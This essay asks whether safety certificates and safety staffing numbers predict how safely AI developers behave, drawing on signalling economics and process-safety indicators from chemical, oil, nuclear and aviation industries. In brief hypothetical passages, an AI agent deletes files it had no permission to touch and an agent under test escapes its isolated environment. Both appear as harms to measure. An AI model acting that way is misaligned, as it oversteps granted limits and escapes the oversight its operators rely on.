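# Whether voluntary safety credentials and staffing indicate AI developers' safety performance

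## Credentials, staffing figures and safety outcomes

A safety credential is recognition by an outside body that an organisation meets a stated safety, security or governance standard. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now hold such credentials, and buyers, insurers, journalists and governments use them to judge how careful a developer is. They also use safety staffing figures, which give the number or share of employees whose main work is to reduce risk from the organisation's products or operations. Both signs are popular because outsiders cannot see most of a developer's safety work, but they can look up a certificate in a minute. For example, a hospital choosing between two AI models cannot attend the meeting where engineers decide whether a worrying test result should delay a launch. It also cannot read either company's incident log, and it will probably never learn which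 risky projects either company turned down.

The hospital needs to know whether the certificate or the headcount predicts how safely the developer will behave. Most of the evidence comes from older industries, and people who argue over it often use one word for several different things.

### Certificates, accreditors and indicators

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes many of the standards behind these credentials. It uses "certification" to mean an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. For a company, that is usually an auditor's statement that the organisation conforms to a named standard within a stated scope. Separate certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates. Accreditation is another organisation's formal approval of a certification body. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude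 models, announced a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI risk. Schellman, a firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued it. That accreditation covers Schellman's competence as a certifier and involves no examination of Claude. Accreditation is also optional, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. In health care, accreditation instead means approval of the hospital itself.

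An auditor can certify how a company manages risk without having tested any of its products, though certification and testing are easy to confuse. ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes testing as determining an object's characteristics, usually in a laboratory, and gives blood tests as an example. It describes inspection as regularly checking a product, such as a fire extinguisher.

Many safety credentials rest on a management system standard, which prescribes processes for managing a risk but sets no level of safety to be reached. The one for workplace safety is ISO 45001. ISO's *Occupational health and safety management systems* (2018) lists its intended outcomes as continual improvement, fulfilment of legal requirements and achievement of the organisation's own objectives, but sets no specific criteria for safety performance. Two factories with very different injury rates can therefore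 both conform. The certificate may also cover only part of a company. The standard definition of a management system, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces, allows its scope to be the whole organisation or only particular functions or sections. A chemical company could therefore hold a certificate that covers its warehouse but not its reactors.

Safety specialists sort measurements into lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator is a count or rate of harm that has already occurred, such as last year's injuries. A leading indicator measures conditions or activities and is meant to change before harm occurs. *Using Leading Indicators to Improve Safety and Health Outcomes* (2019), a guide from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, gives the example of how long a company takes to respond to a hazard report. If responses slow, hazards stay uncontrolled for longer,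 and workers who feel ignored may stop reporting them. Safety staffing is also a leading indicator because it measures an input to safety work.

IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, warns that leading metrics give managers a chance to act on developments but "are also not predictive of the future". Calling headcount a leading indicator expresses a hope that it predicts safety outcomes. Only outcome data can show whether accidents follow when headcount falls.

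### What safety performance would mean for an AI developer

Safety performance is how often and how severely an organisation's activities cause or nearly cause harm, relative to how much it does. For an AI developer, that has to include harm to users, such as a chatbot giving someone dangerous medical advice, and misuse, such as a customer using a model to help with fraud. It also has to include security breaches, such as the theft of customer data or the model itself, and unauthorised actions by the developer's own systems, such as an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) deleting files it had no permission to touch. Near misses, where any of these was under way and a person or a filter stopped it in time, also count.

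A developer could be very good at catching abusive customers and poor at containing its own agents, and there is no strong reason to expect performance on one to track performance on the other. The chemical and oil industries learned this about personal safety (slips, falls, cuts) and process safety (fires, explosions, toxic releases). *Thinking about process safety* (Hopkins, 2009) restates a main finding of the Baker report on the oil company BP, that companies should not treat indicators of personal safety as measures of process safety as well. A single safety score for an AI developer would average its handling of abusive customers with its containment of agents, and would mislead anyone who cared about either.

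Safety records should include near misses as well as disasters. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, says that whether a system failure has a minor or a catastrophic outcome is often purely down to chance. Counting only disasters therefore discards most of the information. The guide classes near misses as lagging indicators, since each one shows that a control has already failed, even if nobody was harmed. But near misses are recorded only if someone notices them, so a developer that installs better monitoring will find more of them, and its record will look worse even as its safety improves. Comparing two developers' near-miss counts makes sense only if both look about equally hard and report about equally freely.

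To compare developers' incident rates, each developer's incident count must be divided by its exposure, the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened. Without exposure figures, an outsider cannot tell whether a low count reflects careful work or little activity. Suppose Developer A has 20 incidents in a year over 200 million agent sessions, and Developer B has 5 over 10 million. A has more incidents but a lower rate, 0.1 per million sessions against B's 0.5. The choice of denominator can reverse the ranking. If A has 10 million users and B has 5 million, A has 2 incidents per million users and B has 1. The number of users may be a sensible measure of exposure for misuse, while hours of agent work with real permissions would probably be better for unauthorised actions.

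A clean record is also weak evidence of safety when the harms are rare. If no event has occurred in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. A developer with no serious incident in 1,000 deployments has therefore shown only that its rate is likely to be below about 3 in 1,000, which is almost no evidence about harms that matter at a rate of one in a million. Credentials and staffing figures are appealing in large part because they are available before the outcome data are.

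### Selection, treatment and prediction

Certified companies may be safer because safer companies seek certification (a selection effect) or because certification makes companies safer (a treatment effect). Either effect can make a certificate predict better future outcomes. People who have evidence only that certificates predict outcomes often write as if they had evidence that certification improves them.

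Economists have had the same dispute over schooling. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two models, one in which education raises a person's productivity and another in which years of schooling may show that the person was already productive. Graduates earn more in both models, so the wage gap alone cannot be used to tell which is right. The models lead to very different conclusions about how much schooling a society should pay for.

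The gap between certified and uncertified firms is the sum of the two effects:

observed gap = (certified firms' rate − the rate they would have had without the certificate) + (the rate they would have had without it − uncertified firms' rate)

The first bracket is the treatment effect and the second is the selection effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that uncertified factories have 5 injuries per 100 workers a year, and that certified ones have 3 but would have had 4 without the certificate. Half of the gap of 2 is then due to treatment and half to selection. Researchers can't observe the 4, so they have to estimate it, typically from the same factories' records before certification and from similar factories that never applied.

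The two effects can also offset each other. If a certificate attracts troubled factories that would have had 6 injuries per 100 workers and lowers their rate to 5, the same as everyone else's, there will be no observed gap between certified and uncertified factories. A buyer would be right to ignore that certificate, but a regulator would be wrong to conclude from the same data that certification does nothing.

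An insurer setting a premium needs to know only whether the certificate predicts safety, not why. A government that plans to require the certificate of every developer needs to know the treatment effect, meaning how much certification itself changes safety, because careless firms would then hold the certificate too and any difference due to selection would disappear. A developer deciding whether the audit is worth its engineers' time also needs to know the treatment effect. There is reason to keep an open mind about both prediction and treatment. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) notes that these standards require only certain processes and procedures, which had left it largely unknown whether certification indicates superior safety performance.

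### When a sign separates careful firms from careless ones

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows why outsiders want a sign of quality they cannot observe. It describes a used-car market in which sellers know the quality of their own car and buyers know only the average. Quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so with full information every car with any value should be sold. At any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2 and the average car is worth 0.75p to a buyer, which is less than the price. Lowering the price does not help, because the best remaining cars then leave the market and the average falls too. Above 2, every owner would sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No cars are therefore sold at any price, even though buyers value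 every car more than its owner does.

Applied to AI, the argument is that testing, monitoring and delay are expensive, and if customers cannot see them, a careful developer bears the expense but charges the same price as a careless one. The analogy with cars is loose, because customers can see much of what a model is worth to them and the AI market has not collapsed. Akerlof himself said he chose cars for ease of understanding rather than realism. But developers still face pressure to spend less on the parts of quality that buyers cannot see and so do not reward.

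Akerlof lists institutions that counteract the effects of uncertainty about quality, including guarantees, brand names, licences and educational certificates. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again. A bare certificate does neither, so its value depends on whether it carries information. Akerlof makes the same point about schools, whose diplomas help their students only if employers find the school credible.

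Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when a sign carries information. He used the word "signal" only for a characteristic that people can change at some cost, such as education. His critical assumption was that this cost is lower for more productive people. If the cost is the same for everyone, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing from it.

In his example, Group I workers produce 1 and Group II workers produce 2. An amount y of education costs a Group I worker y and a Group II worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to anyone else. Getting more than y*, or some but less than y*, adds cost without raising pay, so each worker chooses either none or y*. A Group I worker chooses none if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* must be above 1. A Group II worker chooses y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* must be below 2. For any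 threshold between 1 and 2, all Group II workers get the credential and no Group I workers do. Education raises nobody's output in this example, so the credential predicts performance through selection alone, with no treatment effect.

An audit fee that is the same for every applicant doesn't help a safety certificate distinguish careful developers from careless ones. The work needed to pass might, because a developer that already logs incidents and assigns responsibility for risks has little left to do, while one that does neither has to build those practices or fake them. If consultants can supply documents that satisfy the auditor, passing costs the careless firm less and the certificate becomes less informative. In Spence's example, if Group I's cost drops to y/2, both groups buy the education at every threshold below 2, so it no longer distinguishes them.

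Spence notes that signalling costs can be lower for people with one kind of ability but unrelated to another, so the same signal can be informative for some jobs and uninformative for others. A certificate for documented processes is easier to get for companies that are good at documenting processes. Those companies may also be good at keeping an AI agent within its permissions, but that would need evidence, because Spence's model gives no reason to assume it.

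Staffing is harder to treat as a signal of safety. A careless company pays roughly the same salary for a safety engineer as a careful one does, so hiring one does not distinguish the two. Staffing could still be a signal if safety specialists prefer employers who act on their advice and demand more money from those who do not. That is plausible, but it also needs evidence.

Spence's employers also see how productive a new worker turns out to be, revise their beliefs and adjust the next wage offer, so a mistaken belief about education does not last. Buyers of AI mostly lack this feedback, because severe failures are so rare that few customers will ever have their beliefs corrected by their own experience. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) studied the seals that websites display to reassure visitors and gave two reasons why a worthless seal might survive.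 Some users learn slowly and judge a seal by the good sites that held it earlier. Others never learn, and if there are enough of them the seal stays profitable.

### How far a credential should move a belief

Edelman also derives the condition for a certificate to be good news. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a certificate raises the chance that its holder is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are, counting the sites that never applied. That a large share of good firms hold it is not enough. The size of the revision is easiest to see in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

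posterior odds = prior odds × P(credential | strong safety) / P(credential | weak safety)

The prior odds are the outsider's odds before checking whether a firm has the credential. The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, is the share of strong firms that have the credential divided by the share of weak firms that do.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an outsider thinks a developer has a 50% chance of having strong safety. Among strong developers 90% are certified, and among weak ones 60%. Out of 100 strong and 100 weak developers, 150 are certified and 90 of those are strong, so a certificate raises the probability of strong safety to 60%. The other 50 are uncertified and 10 of those are strong, so the lack of a certificate lowers the probability to 20%.

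The certificate raised the outsider's estimate that the firm was strong by 10 points, and its absence lowered the estimate by 30. A larger change from absence is typical of a credential most firms hold. If weak firms obtain the certificate at the same 90% rate as strong firms, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the certificate is uninformative, however demanding the audit felt to participants. The table uses different invented shares and the same 50% prior.

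| Strong firms certified | Weak firms certified | Probability of strong safety, with certificate | Probability of strong safety, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |
| 60% | 90% | 40% | 80% |

In the fourth row, the credential is rare, so lacking it is hardly evidence against a developer. Such credentials seem to be becoming more common among AI developers. CEPA, a policy institute, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so a customer choosing among those six cannot tell them apart by whether they are certified.

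Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* describes what he believes is a real case of the last row, where a certificate is a bad sign. He compared sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known website certifier at the time, with uncertified sites in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites. To judge trustworthiness, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems gave each web form a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. They also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman found that 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The odds that a site was trustworthy were about 17.5 to 1 with the seal and 39 to 1 without it. Most certified sites were still trustworthy, but visitors who felt safer on seeing the seal had reason to feel less safe.

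Spence's condition suggests an explanation, because a bad site could get the seal almost as easily as a good one. Some of TRUSTe's rules repeated existing requirements of American law or the credit card networks, and by one count that Edelman cites, TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and in the same study it appeared to have positive but limited value.

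TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding, replying that on average 12% of applicants fail to earn the seal and that every certified site has to change something in its policies, practices or website first. It is also fair to object that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed, and that SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not forbid. A site could send its registrants hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for the seal. But most of TRUSTe's reply could be true without affecting the result, because it concerns whether certification improves sites, whereas Edelman tested whether the seal predicts which sites are trustworthy. If the seal appealed most to sites with something to hide, certification could have improved every one of them and still left them worse than the average site.

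The formula can also combine two signs. Suppose a large safety team is, like the certificate, 1.5 times as common among strong developers as among weak ones. If the two signs are independent given the developer's true safety, the ratios multiply to 2.25 and the probability rises from 60% to 69%. But they may well not be independent, because a rich company with a big compliance department can produce both. If one fact explains both signs, multiplying the ratios counts the same evidence twice, and the probability should stay at 60%.

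In practice, nobody knows the shares. Estimating them requires measuring the safety performance of a set of developers independently of their credentials, as SiteAdvisor's tests did for websites.

### Goodhart's law and headcount

Likelihood ratios change once people act on them. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that becomes a target loses value as a measure. When customers or governments start rewarding a sign, weak firms gain a reason to produce it in the easiest way available. The share of weak firms that show the sign then rises towards the share of strong firms that do, and the ratio moves towards 1.

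An example in the OSHA guide shows how workers can meet a safety target, without cheating, and still not prevent injuries. A car assembly line has had 22 injuries from trips and falls in a year, mostly caused by tools and hoses left on the floor, so the managers set a target of one clean-up a day. In one of the guide's scenarios, the workers meet the target but people keep tripping, because the clean-up takes place in the afternoon and the floor is cluttered again by the time work starts the next morning. The target didn't require the floor to stay clear, which was what the managers wanted. They notice the problem because they also count falls, and they move the clean-up to the end of the working day.

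Headcount is easier to manipulate than clean-ups are. A developer that wants a larger safety team can hire more people, but it can also start counting content moderators, privacy lawyers or engineers who improve a model's reliability as safety staff, which could double the number without changing anyone's work. It can hire many junior people, or hire excellent people and give them no power to delay a launch, so that the team has little effect on decisions. Organisation scholars call this sort of gap between formal arrangements and daily work decoupling. It can happen without bad faith, because a manager who has to report headcount every quarter will decide doubtful cases in the way that pleases the report's readers.

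How quickly a measure becomes unreliable depends on how hard it is to fake, which is Spence's condition again. A count of job titles is easy to inflate. A count of people who can block a release, together with a record of the releases they have blocked, would be much harder for a careless developer to fake, because the developer would have to let some releases be blocked. The assembly line also had a second measure, the number of falls, to check the first against. People outside an AI developer who see its headcount rise usually have no comparable count of outcomes.

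## Leading indicators in hazardous industries

Chemical companies deliberately pair their measures, much as the assembly line's managers could check clean-ups against falls. HSE explains how in *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254), which it wrote with Britain's Chemical Industries Association. HSE assumes that readers already have a safety management system. The indicators check whether the controls in that system work, so they cover roughly what a management system certificate leaves out.

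### One barrier, two measures

HSE's method starts with something that could go wrong at a particular plant, such as a leak from a storage tank. A team lists the immediate causes of a leak, including wear, corrosion and overfilling, and then the barriers against each cause. HSE calls these barriers risk control systems. They include inspection, maintenance, staff competence and permits for dangerous jobs.

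For each barrier, the team defines success. For maintenance, success could mean that no safety-critical equipment breaks down because of worn parts. The number of such breakdowns is then the lagging indicator. To find a leading indicator, the team identifies the activities that must go right every time for the barrier to hold, and measures whether people do them. One example is the share of safety-critical equipment that engineers inspect on schedule.

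Each leading indicator needs a tolerance, the point at which senior managers want to hear about a deviation. HSE wants the management team to set this tolerance rather than the person responsible for the activity, who might prefer a generous one. Someone then has to follow up every breach, or there is little point in collecting the data.

HSE bases the method on the psychologist James Reason's model of accidents, in which every barrier has holes and a major accident happens when holes in several barriers line up. HSE adds that a serious failing in one critical barrier may be enough. The leading indicator records holes found by routine checks, while the lagging indicator records those revealed by incidents.

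HSE illustrates the method with a chemical storage site that has two groups of 80 tanks, which hold substances such as petrol, styrene and sulphuric acid. The site's team identifies ten risk control systems and chooses one lagging indicator and at most two leading indicators for each. It rejects the number of fires caused by faulty electrical equipment because such fires should be too rare to count usefully. It also rejects progress against the inspection schedule, though HSE says companies often use it. The team prefers the share of equipment that performs to specification when inspected, because this is closer to the outcome it cares about. For staff, it measures the share of people transferring chemicals who are competent to do so safely, which is very different from measuring the number of people in the safety department.

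### Overdue tests of a safety valve

A pressure relief valve shows why the leading indicator in the pair matters. The valve is the barrier against a vessel bursting. It should open at a set pressure and let the contents escape safely. It may stay closed for years, and if corrosion has seized it, nobody will know until someone tests it or the pressure rises. In an invented example, a plant has 200 such valves that engineers should test every year, and 12 tests are overdue. That is 6%, and if the tolerance is 2%, managers should hear about it that month.

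Reliability engineers have a rough formula for how much a late test matters. If hidden faults arise at a steady rate λ, and each test finds and fixes them, the average probability that a valve fails when the plant needs it is

probability of failure ≈ λT/2

where T is the time between tests. The 2 is there because a fault that arises between two tests has, on average, been present for half the interval by the time of the next one. With λ at 0.02 a year, the probability is 1% with yearly tests and 2% if the tests slip to every two years.

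If the pressure at each valve reaches the set point once every ten years, the 200 valves have to open a total of 20 times a year, and the plant can expect 0.2 failures a year with yearly tests and 0.4 with late ones. Even at the doubled rate, about two years in three will pass without a failure. A manager who watched only the lagging indicator could easily need a decade to notice the increase.

The overdue count also doesn't show whether the tested valves passed, which is why HSE prefers to measure performance at inspection. And a test of whether a valve opens may not show whether it closes again. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 began with a relief valve that stuck open, and how operators reading contradictory instruments misjudged the state of the reactor.

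According to HSE, if the leading indicators are poor but the lagging one is fine, the company is probably measuring something too far from the control that matters, such as attendance at induction training instead of competence at a particular task. If the leading indicators are fine but the lagging one is poor, HSE's explanation is that people are probably carrying out an ineffective control diligently. The valve example suggests that luck could also explain the first case, since a plant with late tests should expect a few years without incidents anyway.

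Certificates and headcounts can't be used this way. A manager who sees the overdue share rise from 2% to 6% can find out which 12 valves need an engineer, but one who sees only that a safety department has shrunk by a tenth can't tell which barrier has weakened, or whether any has. HSE also warns that audits can be too infrequent to catch rapid change, and that some check only that the right systems are in place.

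A large company can summarise the state of its safety barriers for its board. In one scheme that HSE describes, the company-wide indicator for a barrier such as inspection turns red if any site's indicator for that barrier is red. The board can then see a problem at one plant that an average would hide.

### The four tiers of RP 754

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil and gas industry's trade association, has its own standard for process safety indicators, *Recommended Practice 754* (third edition, 2021), which sorts them into four tiers. The thresholds in the table come from *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) that follows the standard's 2016 edition.

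| Tier | What it covers | Examples | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes of material or energy with greater consequences | A death or an injury that keeps someone off work; a fire costing the company $100,000 or more | Public |
| 2 | Escapes with lesser consequences | A recordable injury; a fire costing $2,500 to $100,000 | Public |
| 3 | Challenges to the layers of protection | Near misses, such as a process that leaves its normal limits | The facility |
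| 4 | Operating discipline and the performance of management systems | Overdue recommendations from hazard studies; late checks on safety-critical equipment | The facility |

An event counts in Tier 1 or 2 only if the process itself was involved, which keeps personal accidents out of the process safety figures. For example, a worker's injury from falling off a ladder beside a reactor does not count, but it does if a chemical release caused the fall.

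Tier 4 indicators cover problems such as an overdue valve test. Keim, testifying for API, gave the completion and results of checks on safety-critical equipment as examples, and said that companies must develop and use Tier 4 indicators to conform to the standard. Companies choose these indicators themselves. CCPS suggests, for example, measuring the share of operators who believe that their written procedures are current, accurate and effective.

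CCPS considers Tier 4 indicators too specific to each facility for comparisons between companies. Companies are therefore meant to disclose the releases and fires in Tiers 1 and 2 but use the early warnings internally, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge a company before it has an accident. Certificates are easy to compare, largely because they are so far removed from any particular safety barrier, but this also makes them less informative than indicators that track a barrier closely.

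### Reactors and airliners

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses both performance indicators and inspections to assess nuclear plants. Since 2000, plants have sent it figures every quarter, including the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. A rate above three moves a plant from the green band to white, and higher rates move it to yellow or red. Inspectors grade their findings in the same four colours according to risk, and worse colours from either source lead to closer scrutiny.

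Nuclear plants get a baseline programme of inspections even when all their indicators are green. The case of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio supports this practice. In 2002, while the plant's indicators were green, workers discovered that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid and left only a thin inner lining. The indicators were probably accurate, but they did not measure the thickness of the lid.

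Airlines can measure leading indicators more easily than chemical plants because they can record the same manoeuvre thousands of times a month. If an aircraft is too fast or too high at a set point before landing, its approach is unstable and the pilots should climb away and try again. Flight recorders let an airline work out how often approaches are unstable and how often pilots land anyway. The second figure shows how well pilots follow the rule about trying again, which is one barrier against accidents, and an airline can measure it every week even if it has had no crashes.

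### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Relief devices opened and sent the liquid into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The drum was too small, so the liquid overflowed and ignited, and the explosions and fire killed 15 people and injured 180. Perfect results on tests of the relief devices would not have prevented the disaster, because the devices did open, so the refinery also needed an indicator for the next barrier, the drum.

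The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents. Its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) restates the board's finding that BP and the rest of the industry typically tracked personal safety measures and had no effective system of process safety indicators. In some instances, the board found, BP had collected data that could have served as such indicators but had not used them systematically to improve. The board's full investigation report concluded that the BP refinery's low personal injury rate had given a misleading picture of its process safety.

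In 2007 the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) recommended that API and the steelworkers' union develop the standard that became RP 754. Slides that Keim presented for API show that three unions withdrew from the drafting committee in August 2009, and the CSB later noted that the committee also lacked regulators, community leaders and environmental groups. Although the standard did not fully match its recommendation, the CSB accepted it in 2022 as an adequate alternative.

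Five years after Texas City, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. Managers from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss a day's work. Earlier that day, the crew had tested whether the well was sealed and had accepted the test as a success, although the pressure readings indicated that it was not sealed. The injury record was accurate but contained no information about the cement at the bottom of the well. The following year, Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, based on its incident rate and its measure of potential severity.

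These cases show that process safety can be failing at a site with a good injury record and official praise. But because investigators study the rigs and refineries that explode, the cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Many sites with good injury records have never had a major accident, though injury rates could still be a weak guide to process safety across the industry.

### How much of an injury rate is chance

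The standard American injury measure is the total recordable incident rate, or TRIR. It is the number of work injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid, multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours worked. A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so a TRIR of 1 means about one such case per 100 full-time workers a year. Companies use the figure to choose contractors and assess managers.

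In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) investigated how much of a company's total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, is due to chance. They treat each hour of work as a trial with a tiny probability of injury, so the number of injuries follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a TRIR of 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 5.66. If it has two injuries over the next 200,000 hours, its rate doubles, though its safety may not have changed.

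The paper illustrates this with two hypothetical companies. Company B has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a TRIR of 1.4, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.95. Company C has 24 in 6 million hours, a TRIR of 0.8, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.19. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size, yet a client might well hire Company C because of it. A company would need about 300 million hours, or 150,000 people working for a year, to narrow the interval around a TRIR of 1 to between 0.95 and 1.05.

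The researchers also used real data on monthly injuries, deaths and hours worked at ten construction companies over 15 years. They fitted a model to each company's past rates, repeatedly tested how well it predicted rates left out of the fitting, and used simulations to estimate the role of chance. They concluded that the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is 96% to 98% random, that past rates predict future ones only with at least 100 months of data, and that TRIR has no discernible association with deaths.

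The widely cited 96% to 98% figure deserves some caution. The paper reports 3.26 trillion hours of work over 15 years, which would take about 109 million full-time workers, far more than ten construction companies employ. If the unit should be billions, the number falls to a plausible 109,000, but the version that Hallowell and colleagues released in 2020 also has trillions, and gives the period as 17 years. The paper also explains the percentage as two different quantities, the share of trials in which the best model failed to predict the rate and the share of changes in the rate that are due to chance. "Random" here can only mean that past rates did not predict the variation, since every injury had a cause.

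The confidence intervals do not depend on the construction data, and they are enough to rule out most year-to-year comparisons between ordinary companies.

### Why a good leading indicator can look useless

Noisy injury rates also complicate research on leading indicators, because researchers usually test an indicator by checking whether it is associated with fewer injuries. Hallowell and colleagues acknowledge using TRIR this way themselves, and they list five earlier studies that did the same.

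Statisticians call the effect attenuation. Random error in either measure pulls the observed correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of indicator × reliability of outcome)

Reliability is the share of the variation between sites that comes from real differences between them. Suppose a group of sites averages 2 injuries a year, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 0.5, and therefore a variance of 0.25. Chance adds a variance of about 2, because the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. The reliability of one year's injury count is therefore 0.25/2.25, or about 0.11.

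If a leading indicator measured without error has a true correlation of 0.6 with the underlying injury rate, researchers using one year of injury counts will observe a correlation of only 0.2 on average. They would need about 190 sites for the conventional 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, compared with about 20 sites for a correlation of 0.6. With ten years of counts and no change in the true rates, the reliability of the counts rises to 0.56 and the observed correlation to about 0.45.

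A small study that finds no association is poor evidence against an indicator. It isn't evidence for the indicator either, and attenuation could easily be misused to defend any measure that had failed its tests. A better test would use many more sites, a longer period or a more frequent outcome, such as Tier 3 near misses. Attenuation also weakens the evidence from the missing association between TRIR and deaths, because deaths are much rarer than recordable injuries. That evidence is too weak to support Hallowell and colleagues' claim to have debunked the idea that cutting minor injuries reduces the risk of catastrophic ones.

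### Which comes first

A correlation between an indicator and injuries also does not show which changed first. The best-studied example is safety climate, meaning employees' perceptions of how seriously their organisation takes safety. It looks like a natural leading indicator because a company can measure it with a questionnaire long before anyone gets hurt.

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, pooled earlier studies and separated those in which safety climate predicted injuries from those in which injuries predicted safety climate. For the climate of the organisation as a whole, injuries predicted climate better than climate predicted injuries. Workers may rate their employer lower after seeing a colleague injured, in which case a poor climate score partly reflects past accidents.

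This finding is compatible with safety climate predicting injuries, because climate can reflect earlier injuries and also predict later ones. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) cites the same study, among several, as evidence that climate is a robust predictor of safety outcomes. But a study that surveys workers once and asks about injuries over the past year can't separate these two relationships, and a buyer who treats its correlation as a forecast is likely to overestimate how well the survey predicts injuries.

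Safety activities can have the same problem. One of the five studies listed in Hallowell's paper, by Lingard and colleagues, tracked a large Australian construction project for several years and found that supposedly leading measures sometimes changed after the injury rate did. If managers hold more safety meetings after a month with many injuries, the data will make meetings appear to go with injuries.

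The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins questioned the word "leading" in a 2009 article on process safety. He criticised HSG254, among others, for using the word in two senses. A leading indicator can measure an input or activity, or it can capture faults found in routine checks rather than through incidents. Under the second meaning, a seized relief valve counts towards a leading indicator if an engineer finds it during a test, and towards a lagging one if it is discovered only when it fails to open in an incident.

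Hopkins argued that whether an indicator is called leading or lagging matters much less than whether it shows how well the controls are working. Some who replied defended the distinction, because managers cannot tell whether their efforts cause any improvement unless they know which measures should change first. CCPS acknowledges that no defined line separates Tier 3 from Tier 4, and that whether an indicator in those tiers is leading or lagging depends on how mature a company's safety programme is.

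Hopkins seems right that a plant manager choosing indicators should count seized valves whether they are labelled leading or lagging. But an outsider, who can't fix the valve and wants a forecast, needs indicators that change before accidents happen. A CCPS workshop on metrics teaches companies to test their Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators for "leading value", so it treats their ability to predict as something to check with data.

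### From industrial disasters to AI

HSE's method applies to an AI developer without much difficulty. One hazard is that an agent under test reaches computers outside the test, and the barrier against this is an isolated environment. A leading indicator could be the share of test environments that withstood an attempted escape in the past month, and the lagging indicator would be the number of times an agent got out. A developer could do poorly on either measure even if it held every available certificate and employed hundreds of safety researchers.

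Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI developers have yet to learn what investigators of industrial accidents established decades ago. They describe some of the audits and documentation of AI models as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", meaning that developers perform them without considering how they lead to safe outcomes. HSE made the same complaint about audits that check only whether systems are in place.

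Their argument also weakens the case for indicators that track one barrier at a time. Accidents can happen even when every component works as intended, because the components can interact in dangerous ways. Kroll and colleagues list Reason's model among the older ideas that safety science has moved beyond, because it treats failures as random. In practice, a single cause, such as pressure to finish quickly, can weaken several barriers at once.

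If two barriers each fail 1% of the time, independently, both will be down together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause, that figure rises about tenfold, to roughly 0.1%, while the indicator for each barrier stays the same. This is probably the best argument for measures that describe a whole organisation, since they could reveal that a company is rushed or underfunded, which indicators for individual barriers don't show. Kroll and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a certificate or headcount would reveal this. They warn that a company can't simply install a safety culture. They favour senior safety roles and professional critics, but say that a critic without independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions may provide only the appearance of scrutiny.

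Barkett and colleagues focus on what happens to a warning after someone records it. Before the Challenger space shuttle broke apart in 1986, engineers had documented erosion of the rubber seals in its booster rockets over several years. In HSE's terms, they had a leading indicator. But each shuttle that returned safely made the erosion look more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. HSE's advice could still allow this, because HSE tells companies to review whether their tolerances are too strict or too lenient, and several years without incidents will always make a tolerance look too strict.

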